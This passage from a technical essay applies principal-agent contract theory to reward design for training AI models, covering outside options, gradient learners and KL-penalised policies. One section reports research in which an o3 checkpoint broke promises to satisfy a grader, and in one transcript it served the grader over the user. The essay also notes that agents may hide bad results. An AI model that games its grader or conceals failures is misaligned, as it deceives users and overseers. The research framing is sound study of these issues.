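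The same pattern appears in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow* (Whitmeyer, 2026), which considers an agent that chooses between a safe and a risky action and is penalised for acquiring information. The penalty is the mutual information between the agent's choices and the state of the world. This equals the average KL divergence of its behaviour in each state from its overall behaviour, so it is closely related to the KL penalty. With a fallback, the agent chooses the risky action at least as often as without one, provided that the fallback has some chance of being worse than any given result.

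A fallback can make the first-order approach invalid because it limits how much the agent can lose. Suppose the principal promises a payment b regardless of output, and the agent's best alternative before accepting is also worth b. The proof that the approach fails at the bottom of the range then applies with u(w₀ + b) in place of u(w₀), so if the participation constraint binds, the agent strictly prefers doing nothing to the intended action. Lower risk aversion alone does not make the approach invalid, since the extension of Azevedo and Wolff's theorem covers fairly low coefficients of risk aversion.

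Raising the fallback payment b does not help, because it raises both the floor and the reservation utility. With logarithmic utility, this only scales up the scheme without changing the agent's choice of effort. If someone else provides the fallback, the principal does not have to pay it when the agent leaves. The best scheme may then differ, but the proof still holds if the participation constraint binds.

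The approach can still be valid if the agent gives up part of its outside option by accepting the task, and that part need not be large. In the running example, reservation wealth has to exceed the floor by about 2.4 per cent. With a reservation wage of $18,600, the principal could therefore guarantee the agent up to about $17,000 before the approach failed.

### The reward for refusing as a design choice

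An employer has to take a manager's other job offers as given, but in training the designer often sets the agent's reward for refusing a task, so she partly chooses its reservation utility.

Raising only the reward for refusal does not fix a bad scheme, because it affects whether the agent attempts the task but not how it ranks the ways of attempting it. If giving up is worth more to the agent than the intended action, no reward for refusal can make the intended action best. To obtain the theorem's benefit, the designer would also have to raise the other rewards so that the agent still wanted to attempt the task. She could raise those rewards without offering the option to refuse.

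A reward for refusal can still be useful when tasks vary in difficulty. In the exponential example with pay equal to output, the intended action is worth 0.5 to the agent and giving up is worth about zero. If an open refusal earns 0.2, the agent still attempts the ordinary task. But if effort costs three times as much, the agent's best attempt uses effort 1/3 and is worth only 1/6, so it refuses. The designer then learns that the task was too hard instead of receiving a poor answer.

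The right reward for refusing also depends on when the agent can refuse. A reward for declining at the start sets the agent's reservation utility, while the same reward for stopping after a bad result raises the minimum the agent can receive once it has started. A designer who wants a large gap between the reservation utility and that minimum can reward early refusal more than late refusal. But a low reward for late refusal gives the agent a reason to hide bad results, which is a problem if the designer also wants honest reports of failure.

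### Do present models have a measurable outside option?

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test that resembles a choice between working and declining. Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some of the options were "opt out" tasks, such as doing nothing. Each task received an Elo rating, which rises or falls with each comparison, and the average rating of the opt-out tasks served as a neutral baseline. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2 per cent fell below the baseline, compared with 7.9 per cent of the tasks with a positive impact.

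Anthropic also created 850 simulated users and let the model end its conversations with them at any time. The model most often ended conversations that involved harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content. It seldom ended ordinary ones about coding or legal advice.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, writing a particular phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to continue. Three open-weight models continued real conversations that people had held with other chatbots, and left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of those conversations, depending on the model and method.

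These figures probably overstate how often models would leave their own conversations. Models left more often when an earlier reply came from a different model, which could inflate the rates by up to four times, and 22 per cent of the departures in response to the inserted question were false positives. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate rates of 0.06 to 7 per cent. They also wrote 1,630 test prompts, mostly harmful requests. On these, the median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open-weight models.

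Later tests suggest that the preferences differ between models. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's choices among 3,600 synthetic tasks correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more autonomy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness to the user ahead of its own circumstances. Such a model may need little inducement to accept a task.

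The tests described here vary the task or the user, not the payment. They show which tasks a model ranks below doing nothing, but they don't measure its reservation utility on the same scale as the reward for a task. To do that, an experimenter could vary the payment for one task until the model was indifferent between working and opting out. The resulting figure would then have to predict the model's choices on other tasks.

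Another objection is that these choices are only trained habits. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that prefers doing nothing to designing a virus may just be refusing in another form. Ensign and colleagues reply that developers do not deliberately train models to leave conversations, and that a model can do one without the other. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. The jailbroken models chose to leave without refusing in up to 34 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 2 per cent without a jailbreak.

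This is good evidence that leaving is not the same behaviour as refusing, but training could still have produced both. The two behaviours also seem to overlap. Ensign and colleagues tested three versions of a Qwen model altered to refuse less, and two of them also left less often when asked whether they wanted to go on. They suspect that the prompts used to make the alteration include many on which models would leave, so removing refusals partly removes leaving too. *Model Welfare*, from the same online summary, reports that Mythos Preview's stated preferences correlate with readings from emotion probes, which look for representations of emotions in its internal activity. This correlation makes it less likely that the preferences are only verbal, though a trained habit could also leave internal traces.

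For incentive design, the origin of a preference matters less than whether it is stable and responds to rewards. The evidence on stability is discouraging. Ensign and colleagues found that which prompts a model left varied substantially with the method of leaving. They point out that human preferences also change with the wording of a question, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks inconsistent preferences do not matter. But the theorem requires a single value for the outside option that does not depend on whether the agent leaves by calling a tool or by writing a phrase.

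Training can also change how often a model opts out. A model rewarded for attempting tasks will probably learn to opt out less often, even if its alternatives stay the same. A fixed reservation utility is therefore a more plausible description of a finished model deciding whether to accept a job than of a policy still in training.

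## Does an agent trained by gradient steps respond to local or to global incentives?

An agent trained by gradient steps responds mainly to local incentives, but better search makes it respond to global ones too. The agent in Azevedo and Wolff's model compares every available action and picks the best. A gradient learner instead tries actions near its current one, estimates the slope of its utility and steps uphill. It stops where the slope is zero, which is all the local incentive condition requires.

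The global incentive constraint can wrongly exclude reward schemes under which an agent trained by gradient steps would stay at the intended action. It can also allow schemes under which the agent would never reach that action.

### Where the learner starts

Both errors occur in the exponential-output example, where the intended action is a = 1 and the agent earns a bonus of exp(q)/q for any output above q. The slope of its utility is

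U′(a) = exp(q − q/a)/a² − a.

This is zero at a = 1 and at one other action, which satisfies 3a ln(a)/(a − 1) = q. When q is below 3, the other action is less than 1 and is a local minimum. A learner that takes small, accurate steps moves to a = 1 if it starts above that minimum, and towards zero effort if it starts below.

| Scheme | Agent's utility at a = 1 | Agent's best action | Starting points that lead to a = 1 |
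|---|---|---|---|
| w = y | 0.5 | a = 1 | All |
| 2.72 above q = 1 | 0.5 | a = 1 | Above 0.15 |
| 2.99 above q = 1.5 | 0.17 | a = 1 | Above 0.28 |
| 3.69 above q = 2 | 0 | Tie between a = 1 and giving up | Above 0.47 |
| 4.87 above q = 2.5 | −0.1 | Giving up | Above 0.70 |

At q = 2.5 the global constraint is too strict, because a learner that starts at 0.8 climbs to a = 1 and stays there even though giving up would be better. A principal could exploit this to pay less. The lowest expected payment that works for an agent that finds its best action is about 0.5, but any q below 3 will do for a purely local learner, so the expected payment can fall almost to 1/3. This saving is fragile, because at q = 2.9 a learner whose effort slips below 0.93 does not recover.

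At q = 1.5 the constraint is not strict enough. The intended action is clearly the agent's best, but a learner that starts at an effort of 0.2 drifts to zero.

Sampling makes a low starting point worse. At a = 0.3 and q = 1.5, the true slope is slightly positive, but the agent earns the bonus only 0.7 per cent of the time, so about nine in ten batches of 16 attempts contain no bonus. In those batches, the gradient estimate reflects only the cost of effort, and the update reduces effort. *PC-PG* (2020), which proposes a more systematic way to explore, describes the general problem that the gradient tends to vanish when rewards are sparse and the policy seldom reaches them.

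### Validity, a single peak and concavity

A designer who does not know where the learner will start needs a utility curve whose only peak is at the intended action. The first-order approach can be valid without this, because validity only requires the highest peak to be at that action.

Azevedo and Wolff prove concavity, which guarantees a single peak. But they note in the July 2025 version of their paper that concavity usually requires a much larger increase in reservation utility than the validity of the first-order approach does. In the running example with the manager, concavity requires a reservation wage of nearly $19,000, while validity requires about $1,200.

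A gradient learner can reach the intended action without concavity, however, as long as the curve keeps rising until that point. In the running example, numerical integration shows that the low-effort peak disappears at a reservation wage of about $1,700, where the expected payment is about $27,000. The principal therefore pays only about $500 more to ensure a single peak than to make the first-order approach valid. At that wage the curve is almost flat near $40,000 of effort, so a learner with noisy slope estimates could still stall there, and a cautious designer would pay somewhat more.

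In the exponential example, raising the risk-neutral learner's reservation utility does not remove the valleys from the bonus schemes, but the linear scheme has none.

### When the learner adjusts parameters instead of effort

So far the learner has adjusted its effort directly. Real training adjusts a policy's parameters, which can create obstacles that the utility curve does not have.

One obstacle is that gradient training can be very slow. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a model that chooses among complete answers. Each answer has its own parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. They construct cases in which the model initially gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet needs exponentially many steps to come close to the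 maximum reward, even with exact gradients.

This happens because average reward can rise while the best answer becomes rarer. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 1/6, and a fairly good answer, worth 0.9, with probability 1/2. The rest of the time it gives one of very many worthless answers. The average reward is then 0.62. REINFORCE raises each answer's parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over that average. This product is 0.06 for the best answer and 0.14 for the fairly good one, which is larger because the fairly good answer is more common. Since probabilities must sum to one, the first step lowers the probability of the best answer even though it raises the average reward. Later steps can make the best answer so rare that the algorithm hardly ever learns from it.

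A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve a lot is also weak enough to let the probability of the best answer fall almost to zero. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models with fixed pretrained features, a strong penalty works if the designer regularly resets the reference policy to the latest one. Each stage then moves the policy only a little, but together the stages reach a nearly optimal policy. Small steps can therefore lead to a distant optimum if the model can represent the policies in between.

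If it cannot, the learner may get stuck permanently. DeWeese and Qu (2026) illustrate this in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* with a system that has a left and a right state. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The policy has a single parameter, the probability θ of choosing "right", which is the same in both states. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60 per cent chance of starting on the left, always choosing "right" costs 1.2 in total and always choosing "left" costs 5.4. But a learner that starts with θ below about 0.32 moves to θ = 0, the higher-cost policy of always choosing "left".

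The gradient at θ = 0 measures only the effect of choosing "right" once. From the left state, going right and coming straight back costs 6.8, compared with 5 for staying put. Choosing "right" four times in a row before going back would cost only 4.5, but when θ is tiny, four in a row is so unlikely that it does not affect the gradient. DeWeese and Qu fix this by making the policy repeat each choice for k steps while it learns, and prove that the gap to the best deterministic policy then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

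### What makes a learner less local

Exploration makes a learner compare actions that are further apart. Suppose the learner aims at an average effort m, and its actual effort is spread evenly between m − d and m + d. The slope of its average utility is then

[U(m + d) − U(m − d)]/(2d),

which depends only on the utilities at the two ends of the range.

Under the scheme with q = 1.5, a learner that starts at m = 0.25 without exploration noise gives up. With noise of d = 0.25, it compares an effort of 0.5, worth 0.024, with an effort of zero, worth nothing, so it moves up and eventually approaches a = 1. Noise has the opposite effect at q = 2.5. With d = 0.3, the slope is negative at every m, so the learner gives up even if it starts at the intended action. In both cases, enough noise leads the learner to the peak that a fully informed agent would choose.

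Experiments in a small grid world support the first of these effects. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports that more random policies led to better solutions even when the algorithm used exact gradients, so the benefit did not come from better gradient estimates. However, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that the more noise smooths the objective, the further it departs from the original problem. In the example with q = 2.5, noise of d = 0.2 leaves the learner near the intended action, but its average effort is about 0.95.

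Large updates can also move a learner across a valley. At q = 2.5 and an effort of 1.5, the slope is −0.48. If the learner moves by twice the slope, its effort drops to 0.55, on the far side of the valley, and then declines towards zero.

A designer might instead train many policies from scattered starting points and keep the one with the most reward. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that when a learner samples only policies close to its current one, the result depends entirely on where it starts and how far away it samples. Scattered starts remove the dependence on the starting point. The designer would then keep a policy that works as intended at q = 1.5 and one that gives up at q = 2.5. A population clustered around one policy still depends on where it starts, and *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) counts evolutionary strategies as a form of local search.

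A pretrained language model may not need to cross the valley, because it has already learned from other tasks how to give up, for example with a vague answer. Suppose it gives up with probability p and otherwise takes the intended action. At q = 2.5 its average utility is −0.1(1 − p), which rises linearly up to p = 1. Small steps in p therefore lead it to abandon the intended action, even though small steps in effort would not. How fast this happens depends on how often the model gives up initially. If probabilities depend on parameters as in Huang and colleagues' model, the slope with respect to those parameters is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about ten thousand times smaller when the model gives up once in a million attempts than when it does so once in a hundred.

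More capable models are likely to have learned more alternatives and to try them more often. A reward scheme that kept a weaker model at a local peak may therefore fail with a stronger one. The linear scheme in the example avoids this risk because its local peak is also the agent's best action.

### Learners that remember past incentives

Some learners consider every action but judge each one by its past payoffs. Economists and computer scientists often model them as no-regret learners. Over time, such a learner earns almost as much on average as it would have by always choosing the single action that was best in hindsight. Many simple versions are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's.

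*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows how a principal can exploit a mean-based learner. In its example, three actions cost the agent 0, 1/6 and 1/2 and succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. Success is worth 1 to the principal, who pays the agent a share of it. If she never changes the share, she can earn at most 1/3 per round.

The principal does better by offering slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. During the first half the agent chooses the most costly action, and by the end of it both working actions have the same positive record. Once pay stops, the record of the most costly action falls by 1/2 per round and that of the middle action by only 1/6. The agent therefore switches to the middle action, whose record stays above zero until the last round. The agent works unpaid for the second half, and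 the principal earns an average of 5/12 per round, a quarter more than before.

Neither the local condition nor the global constraint predicts this behaviour when applied to the current scheme. If that scheme pays nothing, both imply that the agent should stop work at once. The general reason, given in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), is that a mean-based learner responds to the distribution of the principal's past actions.

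A no-swap-regret learner avoids this mistake because it also makes sure that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The agent in the example does not, since it would have gained by doing nothing each time it chose the middle action. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) recounts a general result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019). An optimiser can sometimes get more from a mean-based learner than from an agent that responds perfectly to a fixed strategy, but it can get effectively no more than that from a no-swap-regret learner. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) extends this kind of bound to a broad class of principal-agent problems by treating the learner as an agent whose response is only approximately best. The ordinary analysis of a fixed scheme, including its global constraint, is therefore approximately right for a no-swap-regret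 learner.

The principal also needs to know when the interaction will end. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the end date reduces what she can gain by changing the contract over time.

A local learner's behavior also depends on its earlier training. In the exponential example, a designer could train with pay equal to output until effort reaches 1, then switch to the bonus at q = 2.5. Expected pay falls from 1 to 0.4, but a learner that takes small steps stays at the same effort. A mean-based learner would eventually give up, because it compares the past payoffs of all actions, and the total for giving up would come to exceed the others.

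### Does a trained policy pursue reward at all?

All of this treats reward as something the agent wants or its algorithm maximises. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training need not produce a policy that wants reward. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will mostly have been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training will strengthen behaviour directed at those. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, but points out that the proofs assume very thorough exploration, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

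In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano replied that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first over time. He argued that limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly. Steven Byrnes took a middle position, arguing that an agent that comes to care about the task early in training may deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims, so it will not necessarily try to maximise reward.

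Newer evidence counts against the strongest form of Turner's claim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Late in training, the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

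In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewards even ones. The model satisfied the grader instead of the user. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a model that would choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and this is a small instance of that choice. The experiments do not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues also count a model that pleases its grader for some further purpose.

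The fine-tuning changed what the model believed about the grader but did not reward it for keeping or breaking promises in the test. The model still switched between two very different actions, without needing small, separately rewarded steps in between. To the extent that a model acts on such beliefs, the global incentive constraint applies to it directly.

If Turner is right about a particular policy, part of the incentive analysis still applies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that rival accounts of what AI systems will want share the premise that the resulting behaviour earns high reward in training. The curve U(a) can therefore still describe which behaviour training strengthens, even if it does not describe what the policy wants. The local condition identifies the points where training stops changing the policy, and a valley still separates the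 starting points that lead to work from those that lead to giving up. The global constraint matters only for alternatives that the policy tries in training.

The participation constraint is less applicable. A policy that does not value reward has no reason to accept a task for its high reward, so a designer cannot predict what it will do from a better outside option. If the designer announces a new reward scheme after training ends, a policy that pursues reward may change its behaviour immediately, while one that has only learned habits will carry on as before until further training changes them.

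## What changes when the agent can choose any distribution of outputs?

If the agent can choose any distribution of outputs at a smooth, convex cost, the local condition implies the global one at every reservation utility, whether or not the agent is risk-averse. The earlier failures arose because the model represented all behaviour as a single effort level.

In Azevedo and Wolff's model, each effort level produces one distribution of outputs, so an agent that gradually gives up must pass through every effort level in between, including any that leave it worse off. An agent that can mix distributions avoids those levels by giving up slightly more often. The pretrained model in the exponential example gained by doing this under the bonus of 4.87. A local condition that covers this kind of small change would reject that scheme, so flexibility lets the local condition detect a bad scheme, though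 it doesn't make the scheme work.

### One condition for each output

Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, study an agent that chooses a probability distribution μ over a bounded set of outputs, at a cost C(μ). Pay cannot be negative. They assume that C is smooth, so each output x has a marginal cost c_μ(x). If the agent shifts a small share ε of its probability from μ to another distribution μ′, its cost changes by about

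ε ∫ c_μ(x) (μ′ − μ)(dx).

The distribution μ is the agent's best choice if and only if some number m satisfies

u(w(x)) = c_μ(x) + m

at every output that μ produces, and u(w(x)) ≤ c_μ(x) + m at every other output. If one output paid more than this, the agent would gain by making it slightly more likely.

Smoothness makes the first-order condition necessary, and convexity of C makes it sufficient. The agent's expected utility from pay is linear in the probabilities, so the gain from a large shift is exactly the marginal benefits multiplied by the changes in probability. A convex cost function lies on or above its tangent, so the shift costs at least the marginal costs multiplied by the same changes. Therefore, if no small shift is worthwhile, neither is any large one. Convexity is a mild assumption, because an agent that can randomise between two distributions can produce any mixture of them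 at the weighted average of their costs.

The proof also works when the agent can choose only from a restricted set of distributions, as long as the set contains every mixture of its members. The Gaussian distributions in the running example don't form such a set, since a mixture of two Gaussians with different means is not Gaussian. This is why Georgiadis and colleagues warn that their tools don't apply to most versions of the standard effort model.

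Their simplest example has two outputs, failure and success, and an agent that succeeds with probability p at cost c(p). The condition becomes

u(w(1)) − u(w(0)) = c′(p).

This fixes the difference between the two utilities but not their level. With more outputs, the intended distribution still determines the agent's utility from pay at every output it produces, up to the constant m, so the principal can choose only m. The floor on pay sets the lowest possible m, and a good outside option may require a higher one. In the effort model she ties pay to the score, but here she compensates the agent for the marginal cost of each output.

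Letting the agent choose any distribution of outputs removes two earlier difficulties. First, good and bad schemes could tie for the lowest cost when the agent was risk-neutral, but now all schemes that satisfy the local condition differ only by a constant. Second, when reward was free, the first-order approach was valid only if every scheme that met the constraints worked, which is now the case.

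### The KL penalty as an effort cost

Training with a KL penalty of weight β fits this model. For a given prompt, let q be the policy's distribution over outputs and π₀ the reference policy's. Training maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ π₀).

The expected reward is linear in q and the penalty is strictly convex, so J is strictly concave and cannot have two peaks. To find the peak, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

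where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Taking logarithms and substituting for r(y) in the objective gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy and gives the agent a utility of β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result without calculus or a separate argument about convexity. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π* as an updated belief, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

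The last equation also implies that a policy q is worse than π* by exactly β KL(q ‖ π*), however far q is from π*. Adding a constant to every reward raises β log Z by that constant but changes neither π* nor the loss from deviating. The outside option therefore has no effect on whether the scheme works.

A designer with a target policy in mind can solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + m.

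In the exponential example, suppose the reference policy's outputs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/2, the target is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and β is 1. The target density divided by the reference density is exp(y)/2, so the reward must be y plus a constant, which is the linear scheme that worked before. The bonus of 4.87 would put 47 per cent of outputs above the cutoff of 2.5, compared with 8 per cent under the target.

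Georgiadis and colleagues mainly consider costs that always rise as the distribution of outputs improves, and they use this property to prove that pay rises with output. The KL penalty lacks this property because a policy also incurs the penalty for becoming worse than its reference. A KL-penalised policy may therefore need a reward that falls over some range of outputs. The first-order condition does not depend on this property.

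Another difference is that the marginal cost of eliminating an output is infinite. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) points out that, with such a cost, a principal can induce only distributions that give every output some probability. A finite reward can therefore make a bad answer rare, but it can't eliminate it.

### A two-output example

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. The designer wants good answers 90 per cent of the time, and β is 1. The two rewards must differ by

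log(0.9/0.5) − log(0.1/0.5) = log 9 = 2.197.

If rewards can't go below zero, the smallest sufficient rewards are 2.197 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Z is then 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the agent's utility is log 5, or 1.609.

| Probability of a good answer | Average reward | KL penalty | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.5 (reference) | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
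| 0.9 (target) | 1.978 | 0.368 | 1.609 |
| 1 | 2.197 | 0.693 | 1.504 |

If p is the probability of a good answer, the slope of the agent's utility is 2.197 − log(p/(1 − p)). The slope falls as p rises and is zero only at p = 0.9.

The agent accepts this scheme without a top-up for any reservation utility up to 1.609. At a reservation utility of 3, the designer has to add 1.391 to both rewards, raising them to 3.588 and 1.391. The policy still gives good answers 90 per cent of the time.

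In the effort model, the first-order approach failed at the bottom of the range because the relaxed scheme left the agent with less than it could get by doing nothing. That cannot happen here, because an agent that stays at its reference policy gets 1.099 and the local condition ensures that the target is worth more. Without the floor, a designer facing a reservation utility of zero could set the rewards at 0.588 and −1.609, which average only 0.368. The floor raises the average reward the designer must provide, but it doesn't make the scheme fail.

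### When the designer also chooses the target

So far the target has been fixed. If the designer chooses it too, the best scheme depends on what reward costs her.

Suppose first the principal pays the reward out of the output's value y and the agent is risk-neutral. A higher payment for one output costs her more each time that output occurs, but also makes it more likely. These effects balance when y − w(y) equals β plus her average profit. The principal therefore keeps everything up to that level and the agent gets the rest, as if the agent owed a fixed debt. Mattsson and Weibull (2023), in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, obtain a pure debt contract for risk-neutral agents under a family of such cost functions. For agents with a relative risk aversion of 1, the two parties share the surplus above a threshold in fixed proportions. A debt contract has a kink like the one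 that caused trouble in the effort model, but it is harmless here because J is strictly concave for any reward.

Wang and colleagues study the case where reward is free but cannot exceed a maximum B. They treat reward shaping as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a reward and the follower, the language model, responds with π*. Their leader faces no participation constraint.

The scheme gives a reward of B to answers above a quality threshold and 0 to answers below it. Raising the reward for one answer makes the model more likely to give it and less likely to give any other, which benefits the user only if that answer is better than the model's average. The threshold must therefore equal the average quality of the model's answers after the model has adjusted to the scheme.

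For example, suppose the reference policy gives three answers equally often, and the user values them at 0, 1.5 and 2. If B/β is 0.69, a reward of B doubles an answer's weight, and the designer should reward both of the better answers, for an average value of 1.4. If B/β is 3, the reward multiplies the weight by about 20, and the designer should reward only the best answer, for an average of 1.89, because rewarding the middle one too would lower the average.

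Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold by taking ten continuations from the unmodified model, scoring them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and searching for the value that balances the equation. They then replace the step with an S-shaped curve, because with a step, a tiny change in an answer's score can reverse its reward.

They tested the method without retraining the language models, using two steering techniques. ARGS uses the reward model to score possible next tokens, and controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the reward of the finished answer. The prompts came from two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. The table gives the average score under the original reward model.

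| Model and prompts | Steering technique | No steering | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

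The shaped reward also beat two simpler ways of rescaling rewards in all six settings. These exclude controlled decoding with Llama because it failed to improve on the unsteered model even with the original reward. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated answers from the shaped reward at least as good as those from the original reward in about 67 per cent of comparisons. Ties count in the method's favour, so a method that made no difference would also score above 50 per cent.

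These results support the reward design more than they support the model of the agent. The steering techniques approximate π* by reweighting tokens, so the experiments don't show that a policy would find π* through training, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. The results also suggest that the approximation is loose. In theory, a steeper S-shaped curve should bring the user closer to the best possible outcome, but when B was large, the steepest curves made the answers worse.

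### Probabilities and network parameters

The guarantee applies to a policy that can adjust each output's probability directly. A neural network adjusts parameters, each of which affects the probabilities of many outputs at once. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the training objective for a network with parameters θ as

J(θ) = β log Z − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*).

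The objective has the same form as before, but although it is concave in the probabilities, it may not be concave in θ, so training can stall as it did for the gradient learners stuck at low effort. If the network cannot represent π*, its best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π*, and training may encounter several local optima before reaching it. In the extreme case, a network that could vary only one number would reduce to the effort model, including its valleys.

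Training also relies on samples. Suppose the reference policy in the two-output example gave a good answer only once in a million attempts. Under the formula, a reward of 16.0 instead of 2.197 would still make good answers 90 per cent likely. But a batch of 1,000 attempts would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a good answer, and an answer that never appears contributes nothing to the gradient estimate, however large its reward.

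### How strong should the penalty be?

The loss from a deviation is proportional to β, so a weak penalty does little to rule out extreme policies. If the reference policy gives an answer half the time, a policy that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of only 0.693β. If there is no penalty and the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, every policy that always passes is equally good.

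In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman shows that a small positive β breaks this tie in favour of the reference policy restricted to passing answers. But a network usually cannot represent that policy exactly, and the substitute that scores best on the objective can be a poor one. His example has three passing answers and two failing ones. One candidate policy passes 93 per cent of the time and keeps the passing answers in their original proportions. Another passes 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. His figures imply that the second policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

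Experiments with language models show a similar problem. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages a model from giving answers that the reference policy seldom gives, but not from dropping answers that it often gives. A model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts and incur little penalty. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that strengthening the penalty (a larger β) delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but substantially lowered accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

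A weak penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reward. In the two-output example, if the designer makes the gap between the rewards 0.1 too small, the share of good answers falls from 90 to 89 per cent. With β at 0.05, the correct gap is only 0.11, and the same mistake reduces the share to 55 per cent.

### When the reward is wrong or too coarse

The first-order condition ensures that the policy is optimal for the reward it receives, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Wang and colleagues observed this gap when they raised the reward strength, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2 without capping the reward. The reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers as at least equal to the unsteered ones in fewer than 40 per cent of comparisons. Capping the reward at 2 per token prevented this. If rewards lie between 0 and B, no answer's probability can grow by a factor of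 more than exp(B/β), which limits the damage a wrong reward can do.

A reward can also be accurate but too coarse. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* extends the flexible model to a principal who sees only a signal of the output. The first-order condition remains necessary and sufficient, but she may be unable to satisfy it for the distribution she wants. For example, an automatic grader that checks only whether an answer is correct gives the same reward to a bare correct answer and a well-explained one. If the reference policy gives bare correct answers three times as often as explained ones, π* does too, however large the reward for correctness.

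## How can a reward scheme be computed when the local condition is not enough?

A designer can solve the problem with the local condition, search all the agent's actions for one the agent would prefer, add a constraint that rules it out, and repeat. Azevedo and Wolff's program does this in milliseconds for models like the running example. Researchers in reinforcement learning more often try to ensure that a zero slope is enough, or estimate directly how a training run responds to the reward.

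### The first-order approach in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call reward design a bilevel problem because it contains one optimisation inside another. The designer picks reward parameters x, and training then picks policy parameters θ. The designer maximises her own objective F(x, θ), subject to the requirement that

θ maximises J(θ, x),

where J is the agent's objective. Enforcing this exactly would mean training an agent to its optimum for every x she considers. Many methods therefore require only that J has zero slope:

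∇J(θ, x) = 0, with the slope taken in θ.

This is the local incentive condition. Bai and colleagues write the hidden-action problem in bilevel form and call the same replacement the "first order approach" in bilevel problems generally.

The zero-slope condition also predicts how the agent will respond to a small change in the reward. The slope has to stay at zero, so θ must change at the rate

dθ/dx = −(∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²J/∂θ∂x.

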